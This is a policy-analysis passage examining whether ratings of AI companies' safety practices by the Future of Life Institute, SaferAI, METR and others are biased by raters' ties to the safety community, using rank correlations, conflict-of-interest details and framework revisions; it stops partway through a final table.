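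Two of the Index's Information Sharing indicators concern the Future of Life Institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the Institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose credit for not supporting the rater's campaign.

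The effect on the overall score is small. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, going from an F to an A+ on both indicators would add about 0.14 points, only about half the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But answering the survey could add up to 0.07 points by itself, and Z.ai, which answered, is only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

A third indicator in the domain covers companies' positions on AI safety laws. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on policy. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 53. The Institute doesn't disclose who graded which domain, so she may not have graded this one. Whoever graded it, a company could test its models carefully and still think a particular bill is badly drafted.

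Some rating criteria overlap with the ties an influence study measures. The Existential Safety domain includes an indicator for supporting outside safety researchers through mentorship, funding, access to models and collaboration. If the study also counts such collaboration as a tie, the same activity raises both a company's measured ties and its score, whether or not the ties had any influence. The researcher would need to remove the indicator or define ties differently.

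SaferAI can better answer this kind of objection because its criteria come from older industries. Companies with no connection to the community could have learned about audit committees from banks. OpenAI and Naver share the top mark of 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk, while Anthropic gets 25%.

However, at least one of SaferAI's criteria, having an oversight body outside the board of directors, fits Anthropic unusually well. Anthropic gets 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company consults on changes to its policy and informs about deployment decisions. Google DeepMind gets 10% and the other ten companies get 0%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, this score would add about 1.2 points to Anthropic's total, slightly more than its lead over OpenAI. An extra check on the board may well be a good idea, but Anthropic's first place could depend on SaferAI including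 this criterion.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies outside the five frontier developers had the best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, or 24 in another version of their paper. This is evidence that the leading companies weren't the only ones that could do well on the checklist. But seven of the twelve companies are outside the five, so they would have led on about 38 criteria if every company had an equal chance of getting the top mark on each. They may have led on fewer simply because the frontier developers wrote better frameworks. Being a frontier developer isn't the same as being close to the community, since the five include Meta and xAI, and the other seven include G42, which had help from SaferAI.

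### Reviewers, boards and funders

The Future of Life Institute lists these affiliations for its reviewers:

| Reviewer | Affiliations |
|---|---|
| Robert Trager | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Tegan Maharaj | HEC Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute |
| Sharon Li | University of Wisconsin-Madison |
| Sneha Revanur | Encode |
| Yi Zeng | Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
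| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley, and its Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| David Krueger | University of Montreal, Mila, and the nonprofit Evitable |

Russell, Krueger and Trager have clear links to the community. Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk and was a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for several of the rated companies. The others come from a wider range of backgrounds. At least one reviewer doesn't share the community's usual priorities and described the focus of companies' risk assessments as "out of touch with the reality of risks".

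The Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest but acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably affect their judgments. Its survey asks companies about their financial and governance ties to outside testers, and whether the testers depend on them commercially. Publishing the same information about each reviewer would help readers judge the panel's independence.

The Institute's leadership has more direct ties to rated companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* listed Jaan Tallinn and Victoria Krakovna on its board in early 2025. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and had earlier invested in DeepMind. Krakovna is an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the Institute $10 million in 2015. The three companies' grades range from C+ to F, so a connection to the Institute doesn't guarantee a good grade.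 The board doesn't grade companies, but the Institute chooses the indicators, the reviewers and the evidence.

METR is funded by donations from large general foundations such as Pew and Packard, and from funders in the community, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving. METR now says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an older post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder described a looser rule under which some employees could give. She also mentioned that companies give METR free access to their models, in several cases for research as well as evaluations. A company could withdraw that access, so METR has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

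SaferAI is a small organisation, so it may depend heavily on a few donors. Its leadership said on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, that it planned to use part of the next $300,000 in funding to pay its executive director, who had been living on other grants. Zach Stein-Perlman said when he launched AI Lab Watch that he had no funding for it, which removes one source of pressure, though his own views could still affect his ratings.

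The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that AI safety has a particular problem because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has personal links to a company that the field evaluates. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The article discusses SaferAI as an example of an organisation in this position. It reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job affected any grant, but points out that nothing would have prevented it.

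These connections are good reasons to check the scores for bias, but none of them shows that a score was wrong. A rater could also react to a connection by scoring more strictly, to avoid looking biased.

### SaferAI, METR and G42

The most specific conflict of interest concerns G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 says it built its framework in collaboration with SaferAI and METR. SaferAI then scored the framework and ranked it third of twelve, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in two footnotes, one attached to the ranking.

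G42 said in a press release that the two organisations' insights helped shape its strategies for governance and reducing risk. It also ranks highest in those areas, coming second of the twelve for governance and fifth for treatment, compared with sixth for both identification and analysis. Its third place overall depends on its governance score.

SaferAI's advice could have raised G42's score by improving the framework itself, by showing G42 how to describe its controls in terms that match SaferAI's checklist, or by making the raters more generous to a document they had helped to write. The published reasoning gives some support to the first explanation, because at least one difference in scores follows from what the documents contain. G42 gets 90% for promising outside audits every year, while Anthropic gets 75% for promising them approximately every year and restricting them to whether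 it followed its procedures.

No other rating provides an independent check on G42's position. The Index and AI Lab Watch don't cover the company. METR lists all nine elements in G42's framework, but METR also helped G42 with that framework.

G42 is also an example of the influence the study is trying to find, because two organisations from the community helped it write its safety policy. Removing G42 because of the conflict of interest would discard one of the clearest cases, but its score is open to doubt. The researcher should therefore report the result with and without G42.

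### Access and familiarity

Companies also differ in how easily raters can learn about them. A company that regularly deals with safety nonprofits probably finds their surveys easier to answer, and may already know which facts the rater wants. For instance, neither Meta nor Google DeepMind has published a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers could still consider some of their whistleblowing practices, partly because of their survey answers. A company that ignored the survey would have had to publish similar information elsewhere to get credit for it.

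A company's willingness to answer can change, however. xAI took part in earlier surveys but didn't answer the one in 2026, and unfamiliarity with the Institute is unlikely to be the reason.

Companies based in China may face a larger problem. US developers often explain their safety practices in voluntary public documents. Chinese law requires companies to register algorithms and assess security before launching some services, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Companies submit much of this work to regulators, so a rater who searches for voluntary commitments could miss it. The Institute therefore gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain, and suggests that those rules may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments.

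The summary seems to have helped the Chinese companies. The Institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". This may even overcorrect, since reviewers can learn from a law what a company has to do but not how well it does it. But the Institute also criticised the companies' strategy of leaving long-term safety to the government as passive.

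Chinese law also can't explain all of their low grades. According to the Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. A company could apparently follow every rule without testing whether its model helps with biological weapons.

Language and distance explain the other low scores even less well. Mistral, which is French, came last, but xAI also failed and is American. If reviewers marked companies down only because they were hard to read about, xAI should have done better.

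SaferAI avoids some of these problems by reading only frameworks. One reason it does so is that companies publish different amounts, so counting everything could favour the larger ones. But a company still needs to know what a good framework looks like, and contact with the community is one way to learn this.

### Leniency or higher expectations

Raters might give companies they like the benefit of the doubt, even when the evidence is the same. Anthropic is the obvious company to check because it has strong ties to the community and ranks first in SaferAI's ratings, AI Lab Watch and the Index.

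The reviewers' comments on Anthropic don't seem lenient. One wrote that its retreat on its framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Several described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic also drew criticism for its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had dropped their bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were looking for defence work. Yet the Institute says that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which suggests that they may expect more of it. Another possible explanation is that the reported strike gave them something specific to criticise.

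Others in the community have also criticized Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that the company's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first but recommended that it replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and establish stronger safeguards for military use of its models.

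This criticism is consistent with Anthropic's first place, because the best of nine companies can still be unsafe, and Anthropic's grade was only a C+. Harsh criticism also doesn't rule out leniency, since reviewers could dislike a company's plans and still read its documents more charitably than an unfamiliar company's.

Criticism also depends on how much access raters have. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for its review, which let METR find weaknesses that outsiders couldn't have seen. A company that shares nothing avoids that kind of criticism, so the number of critical reports about a company is a poor measure of how strictly raters treat it.

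The community doesn't have a single attitude to Anthropic. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. The Index's reviewer saw this as damage to the whole system of frameworks. Stelling and colleagues didn't score the new version, but they treated Anthropic's published reasoning as an example of how a company can revise its framework more openly than xAI and Google DeepMind, which made changes without clear justification.

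A sceptic could see that contrast as favouritism, but it could also be fair, because Anthropic did publish its reasons. We can't tell which without knowing how SaferAI would have described xAI if xAI had published similar reasons.

So the evidence points in both directions, and a researcher shouldn't assume that any bias favours companies close to the community.

### How closely the ratings agree

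One defence of the ratings is that different raters rank companies similarly. The table compares the rankings of the five companies that appear in SaferAI's assessment, AI Lab Watch and the recent editions of the Index. A rank of 1 is the best among the five.

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
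| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

For five companies, the rank correlation is 1 − 6S/120, where S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two positions. Between SaferAI and the Winter 2025 Index, Meta's positions differ by two places and Google DeepMind's and xAI's by one each, so S is 6 and the correlation is 0.7. The Future of Life Institute had the five companies in the same order in summer 2025 as in winter, so the correlation for that edition is also 0.7. In the Summer 2026 edition, only Meta and Google DeepMind are in different places from SaferAI's order, and the correlation is 0.9.

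There are just 120 possible orders for five companies, so it's easy to count how many would agree this well by chance:

| Ratings compared | Rank correlation | Orders that agree at least this well |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and the Winter 2025 Index | 0.7 | 14 of 120 (11.7%) |
| SaferAI and the Summer 2026 Index | 0.9 | 5 of 120 (4.2%) |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 0.7 | 14 of 120 (11.7%) |
| AI Lab Watch and the Summer 2026 Index | 0.9 | 5 of 120 (4.2%) |

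About one in nine random orders would match SaferAI's with a correlation of at least 0.7. The 0.9 is more impressive, but the whole improvement comes from Meta moving ahead of xAI, and their AI Lab Watch (2025) scores are only two points apart. The four rows also reuse the same few orders, so they aren't separate confirmations.

The raters also share material, which is a bigger problem. The Index takes its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI and refers to evidence SaferAI provided. Its list of companies' safety research extends AI Lab Watch's list with newer work and more companies. Some of its benchmark results come from the Center for AI Safety. If SaferAI missed a clause in a company's framework, the Index's reviewers could easily miss it too, and the two ratings would agree because of the shared mistake.

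Suppose that two raters score a company, and that each score is the sum of the company's true practice, an error that both raters share, and an error of the rater's own. If the three parts are independent and have equal variance, the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.67 with each other but only 0.58 with true practice. Now suppose that there's no shared error and that true practice has twice the variance. The ratings will still have a correlation of 0.67 with each other, but each will have a correlation of 0.82 with true practice. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell which case applied.

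### Lessons from corporate ratings

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings of hundreds of companies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

They divided the disagreement into three sources. Differences in which subjects the agencies include (scope) explained 38% of it. Differences in the indicators used to assess the same subject (measurement) explained 56%, and differences in the importance given to each subject (weight) explained only 6%.

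The AI ratings differ in scope, measurement and weighting. The Index includes military work and SaferAI doesn't. Both cover outside testing, but SaferAI scores whether a company promises to allow it, while the Index scores whether tests took place. Governance counts for a quarter of SaferAI's total and a sixth of the Index's. The disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind seems to come mostly from scope and measurement, so it could arise even if neither rater is biased.

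Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found what they call a rater effect, in which an agency that gave a company good marks in one category tended to give it good marks in others. They could detect this because the agencies had different opinions of the same companies. If several AI raters shared a favourable view of Anthropic, comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it. The AI ratings' higher correlations therefore don't show that they are better than ESG ratings, especially since the correlations are based on five companies instead of hundreds.

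### A rater from outside the community

A better test is to compare the ratings with one from outside the raters' community, such as Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. University researchers produce the index, which rates how much developers disclose, and catastrophic risk is only a small part of it.

Its 2025 edition ranked the five companies in the order Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI. AI Lab Watch has the same order. That order has a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's ratings and 0.9 with the Summer 2026 Index, so Anthropic's lead among the five doesn't depend entirely on raters from the community.

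The Stanford researchers haven't always put Anthropic ahead. In their first edition, in 2023, Meta scored 54 out of 100, OpenAI 48, Google 40 and Anthropic 36. They also rate companies that the safety ratings mostly leave out. In 2025, IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI got 14. IBM hasn't published a framework for severe risks, but the researchers rate openness about models, which is different from planning for catastrophes.

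This comparison makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the order, but it can't show that the order reflects testing. The Stanford index rewards disclosure even more directly than the others do.

In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by only one of 30 indicators. Anthropic therefore stays near the top when the criteria come from a government agreement, though not always first.

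### Removing the domains closest to the community's concerns

Another check is to recalculate the Index's ranking without its Existential Safety and Information Sharing domains. Existential Safety covers companies' plans to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities, a subject that the Institute says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. Information Sharing includes the survey, the superintelligence statement and companies' positions on regulation. If these two domains were responsible for the ranking, removing them should change it.

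The table converts the Summer 2026 letter grades into numbers and averages them. These averages differ slightly from the published scores because letter grades omit the decimals.

| Company | All six domains | Without Existential Safety and Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.78 |
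| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The order is the same in both columns. It differs from the published ranking only in placing Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, a result of using letter grades. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI gets slightly larger.

The lower part of the ranking was less stable in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition. Removing the same two domains leaves the top three in place but drops xAI from fourth to joint last. The domains closest to the community's concerns therefore helped xAI, not just the companies with the strongest ties to the community.

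This check tests only whether the community's favourite subjects decide which company ranks first. It can't detect a bias that affects every domain, because the same panel graded the four remaining domains, and one of them still includes SaferAI's indicators. If reviewers had raised Anthropic's grade by a full letter in every domain, for example, removing two domains would leave that advantage in the other four. Correcting for it would lower Anthropic's score from 2.68 to 1.68 and put the company third, behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Detecting that kind of bias would require raters who didn't know which company they were grading.

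## How scores change over time, and what changes them

A constant bias would matter less to a study that followed each company through several editions of a rating. If raters always gave Anthropic half a grade too much, its old and new scores would both be too high by the same amount, and the change between them would still be right. This is a good reason to use before-and-after comparisons, but only if the researcher can work out why a score changed.

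A company's score may change because the rater changed its method, or because the company changed its practice or rewrote its documents, sometimes under outside pressure such as a new law. An influence study has to consider such pressure separately, because a company might have added a clause to comply with the law whether or not it had ties to the safety community.

### SaferAI's change of method

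In July 2025, TIME reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower in SaferAI's second assessment than in its first, from October 2024. OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind for second place. Meta had risen from 14% to 22%, and xAI from 0% to 18%.

By the second assessment, SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and model cards. This change was likely to lower Google DeepMind's score even if the company did nothing differently. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

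Anthropic's score fell for at least two reasons. Days before it released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, the company dropped a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models that capable. SaferAI attributed part of the fall to this change, and said its more detailed method explained some of the differences between the two assessments. It didn't publish a figure for either effect, so neither company's lower score is evidence that its safety practice got worse. SaferAI could separate the causes by applying its 2025 criteria to the frameworks that existed in October 2024.

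xAI's rise is easier to explain. The company didn't publish even a draft framework until February 2025, so in the first assessment it had no framework to score.

Scores can also change slightly when raters check their own work. Anthropic scored 35% in July 2025 and 34% in the later paper, although both scores were for the same version of its policy.

### What changed between editions of the Index

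Each of the last three editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had different indicators, companies and reviewers, although the institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow companies over time.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Main changes to the indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | Dropped two robustness tests; added a set of safety benchmarks and three voluntary commitments |
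| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | Added safety incidents and military use |

The Future of Life Institute also moved its indicator on lobbying from the Governance domain to Information Sharing in Winter 2025. Anthropic's Governance grade then fell from A- to B-, even though the Institute listed governance among Anthropic's improvements. OpenAI's grade rose from C- to C+, while the Institute was urging it to lobby less against state laws. Moving the indicator would tend to lower Anthropic's grade and raise OpenAI's, since Anthropic had been more supportive of such laws. But two reviewers also joined the panel in that edition, and they may have had different standards.

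Risk Assessment had the same six indicators in all three editions, so its grades should be easier to compare. But between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, six of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade, Google DeepMind kept its C+, and only Meta improved. OpenAI took the lead in this domain even though its grade fell from B to C+. Most of the industry may have started testing less, but it seems at least as likely that the panel became stricter or expected more from newer models. Researchers should therefore compare a company's change in grade with the changes at other companies.

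Overall scores can also stay about the same when changes in component grades cancel out. Anthropic scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in the three editions, while its Risk Assessment grade rose from C+ to B and then fell back to C+, and its Safety Frameworks grade rose from C to B-.

### Rewritten frameworks at xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. The team marked the affected criteria again using the same checklist, so these are the clearest cases of a change in documents lowering marks.

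In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI says only that it "may also provide" outside testers or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also committed in the draft to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations, but changed this to "we may notify" in August. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's marks for outside checks on its safeguards and evaluations, external audit, escalation procedures and information sharing.

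Google DeepMind's revision of its framework from version 2.0 to 3.0 lowered its marks on several other criteria. In the table, a "safety case" is a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Criteria with lower marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Lists the evidence to use, such as misuse incidents and further tests | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" | Checking that protections still work |
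| Safety cases | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Checking that protections still work |
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | Refers to "historical rates" | Defining risk indicators; risk tolerance |
| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition | Defining risk indicators; risk tolerance |
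| Competitors' models | No provision | A small added risk compared with competitors can help justify deployment | Risk tolerance |
| Oversight | Names three councils | "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge to management |

These edits don't show that either company tested less. Google DeepMind's three councils may have gone on meeting exactly as before.

The same revision, Version 3.0, also added material on harmful manipulation and misaligned models, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised. Google DeepMind's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from D+ in Summer 2025 to C+ in Winter 2025. SaferAI's overall score for the company was 20% before and after the revision, so the gains may have offset the losses. A study would therefore find a large improvement if it used the Index, but no change if it used SaferAI's total.

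*Silent Revision* traces individual commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven companies and codes each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed meaningfully, 75% were weakened, removed or moved. Companies also added 173 new ones. These additions can raise a company's score even when most changes to its existing commitments weaken them, because a new commitment can earn credit on a criterion where the company had none.

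| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

These counts treat a small loss of detail and the loss of a central promise as one change each. Claude models did much of the coding, including that of Anthropic's policies, and the paper's author settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample and found a slightly smaller share of weakened commitments, though still more than three quarters. The general direction is therefore more reliable than the exact counts.

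Raters can't rely on companies' announcements to find these changes. xAI published no explanation of its revision. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it didn't fully identify any of the 17 weakened commitments. Companies also replaced nine files with altered text but didn't change the version number, though only two of the replacements made a meaningful difference. A researcher should therefore save a copy of each framework along with its score.

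### Anthropic's pause commitment

The largest revision in the table is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. Version 2.0, from October 2024, had already loosened this commitment by allowing interim measures if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. *Silent Revision* found no mention of this earlier change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

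Anthropic's account of the 2026 revision is about 14,000 words long but leaves out some smaller changes, such as dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger protections.

SaferAI's 2025 scores and METR's table predate this version, while the Index covers it. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change, but the company's grade for Safety Frameworks still rose from C+ to B-.

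The rise could be as small as 0.05, since Anthropic scored 2.65 in this domain in Winter 2025 and a B- starts at 2.7. The grade also covers the whole framework, so other strengths could outweigh the lost commitment. Reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed definitions and thresholds, outside checks on whether it follows its procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports.

SaferAI's total wouldn't change much either. If all 65 criteria counted equally, cutting Anthropic's mark for halting development from 50% to zero would lower its overall score by about 0.8 points. A researcher who wants to know whether companies still promise to pause should look at that criterion rather than the totals, where the most widely discussed policy change of the year could easily go unnoticed.

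### Changes in practice, and xAI's fall

The clearest case of a change in practice affecting a grade is Anthropic's switch to training on users' conversations by default, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Until August 2025, Anthropic was the only company in the Index that didn't do this. The Future of Life Institute says the change contributed to Anthropic's lower score for Current Harms, which fell from B- to C+. The benchmarks in that domain changed in the same edition, so the size of the policy's effect on the grade is unknown.

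A change in testing did not visibly lower Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade. In Summer 2025, the Institute praised Anthropic for conducting the only biological risk trials with human participants. In Winter 2025, it listed the lack of a new trial as a deterioration, but the grade rose from C+ to B.

xAI's fall from fourth to seventh place in Summer 2026 is harder to explain. It was the first edition since the original one in which the company didn't return the survey. Reviewers also criticised its tests and the sexualised images people had made with Grok. DeepSeek and Z.ai are useful comparisons because DeepSeek answered neither survey and Z.ai answered both.

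| Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | xAI | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the survey | Yes, then no | No, then no | Yes, then yes |
| Risk Assessment | D to D- | D to F | D+ to F |
| Current Harms | F to F | D+ to D- | D to C- |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ to D | F to F | D- to D- |
| Existential Safety | F to F | F to F | F to F |
| Governance | D to F | D to F | D to F |
| Information Sharing | C to D | C- to D- | C- to D |
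| Overall score | 1.17 to 0.65 | 1.02 to 0.47 | 1.12 to 0.88 |

The image incidents can explain only a small part of the fall. They count under Current Harms, where xAI already had an F and a score of 0.57. Even a drop to zero there would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1, out of a total fall of 0.52. The criticism of its tests can't explain much either, since the drop from D to D- in Risk Assessment accounts for at most 0.08.

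Most of the fall came from Governance and Information Sharing. A missing survey would probably matter most in these domains, because almost half the survey questions are about whistleblowing and taking part in the survey is itself an indicator. But DeepSeek fell by the same amount in both domains although its participation had not changed, and Z.ai also dropped to an F in Governance although it answered the survey. The panel may therefore have become stricter towards companies with little public evidence.

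xAI's fall looks more dramatic as a change in rank than as a change in score. DeepSeek lost slightly more points but fell only from seventh to eighth, because fourth and eighth place had been just 0.19 points apart in Winter 2025. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fell by 0.30 on average. If that was a general change in grading, about 0.2 points of xAI's fall would be specific to xAI, though an average of three companies is a rough guide.

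The published grades don't show how much of that remainder comes from weaker practice and how much from missing answers. The Institute could estimate the split better by asking reviewers to regrade xAI's Winter 2025 evidence without its survey answers. Meta's rise from sixth to fourth is also hard to attribute, because Meta started returning the survey and reported more tests in the same edition.

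### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but signing is one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August. According to *Silent Revision*, signatories have to:

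- keep a safety and security framework and assess it at least every twelve months
- include a changelog with each update, stating how and why the framework changed
- give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is a documented case of legal pressure changing a company's documents. Its first version appeared in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, and its promise to explain material updates within 30 days follows the law's wording almost exactly. *Silent Revision* also found that some commitments about security audits no longer appear in the Responsible Scaling Policy but remain, in a looser form, in the compliance framework. A rater who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy would think those commitments had disappeared.

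Before any government asked for frameworks, publishing one, as Anthropic did in 2023, showed that a company had chosen to do so. Publication became weaker evidence of choice in 2024, when companies promised governments in the Seoul commitments that they would publish. Now that California requires large developers to publish, a new framework from one of them is weak evidence that the safety community persuaded it. The contents can still be informative where a company promises more than the law requires.

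The community may also exert influence through the law, since Encode co-sponsored it. Comparing companies with strong and weak ties to the community would miss this influence. In an invented example, strongly tied companies' frameworks score 30% and weakly tied companies' score 10% before a law that the community helped to pass, and they score 32% and 24% after it. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, so the community seems to have lost influence during the period when it changed the most frameworks.

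A legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee stronger commitments. In revisions before 2026, 78% of changed commitments became weaker, disappeared or moved, compared with 72% afterwards. There are too few revisions to tell whether the law made any difference.

### Whether ratings change the companies they rate

Ratings can also put pressure on companies. Measuring something can change it, an effect called reactivity that researchers have studied in other fields.

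*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examines several hundred companies with environmental ratings that guided socially responsible investors. Companies that received poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than other companies did, especially where improvement was cheap or the benefits were large. Chatterji and Toffel had emissions data from another source, so they could check that the companies had not only changed their paperwork.

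*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), a study of American law schools by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, found that schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores because those scores counted in a magazine's ranking. Some schools also moved students with lower scores into part-time programmes that the ranking left out. Both changes could raise a school's rank without improving its teaching.

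After a low score for outside testing, an AI company might hire testers or only add a paragraph about it to its framework.

No AI developer seems to have said publicly that it revised its safety framework because of a rating. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but the article mentions no specific policy change. He also has an interest in the Index being influential. His evidence was that more than half the companies now answer the survey, compared with almost none at first. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) similarly presented five companies' participation as a win for transparency, but the number was still five in 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

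Meta's participation in the survey is one of the better candidates for a change made in response to the Index. The Winter 2025 edition recommended that Meta complete the survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got the same recommendation and still didn't answer.

Whistleblowing policies may be another case. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs in full, as OpenAI had done. Anthropic promised to do so by the winter edition and had published its policy by Summer 2026. The timing fits a response to the rating, but California's law, which also protects whistleblowers, could also explain the publication. The other three companies hadn't published theirs a year after the advice. OpenAI had published its policy only after media reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, so press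 coverage may have influenced OpenAI more than any rating did.

Other companies have disputed the ratings. Google DeepMind told TIME that the two 2025 assessments didn't take all of its safety work into account. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights.

If a rating from the safety community leads a company to rewrite its framework, the community has influenced the company, and a study shouldn't remove that change as measurement error. But the rating would then be both a cause of the change and the measure of it. The improvement would also tend to appear on the rater's published criteria, so the score could exaggerate how much the company had changed in areas those criteria don't cover. A company's first rating avoids part of this problem, because the company couldn't yet have responded to its own result.

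## What a comparison of developers can show, and better measures

A developer's score depends on its testing, its documents and its rater, and also on chance:

score = testing + documentation + rater bias + noise

Noise includes accidents, such as a missed clause or a borderline mark. Testing affects SaferAI's ratings only indirectly, through what good testers enable a company to write in its safety framework.

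In an influence study, the difference between two groups' average scores has the same four parts. A significance test can rule out noise as the whole explanation, but it can't show how much of the remaining difference comes from each of the other three parts. Rating fifty companies instead of twelve would shrink the noise but leave those three parts unchanged.

### SaferAI's 2025 scores as an example

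Suppose a researcher counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as strongly tied to the safety community, and the other nine companies with frameworks as weakly tied. This grouping is only an illustration, and a real study would first have to define a tie. Stelling and colleagues' scores average 29.0% for the first group and 15.8% for the second, a gap of 13.2 percentage points.

There are 220 ways to pick three companies out of twelve. If ties had nothing to do with scores, each of the 220 would be equally likely to be the strongly tied group. Only three give a gap of at least 13.2 points: the actual grouping, and the two in which G42 or Meta replaces Google DeepMind. That is 1.4% of the groupings, which most journals would accept as statistically significant.

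G42 is hard to classify because SaferAI and METR helped with its framework. The table shows the results when the researcher reclassifies it, leaves it out, or uses a much narrower definition of a tie.

| Companies counted as strongly tied | Gap in points | Groupings with a gap at least as large |
|---|---|---|
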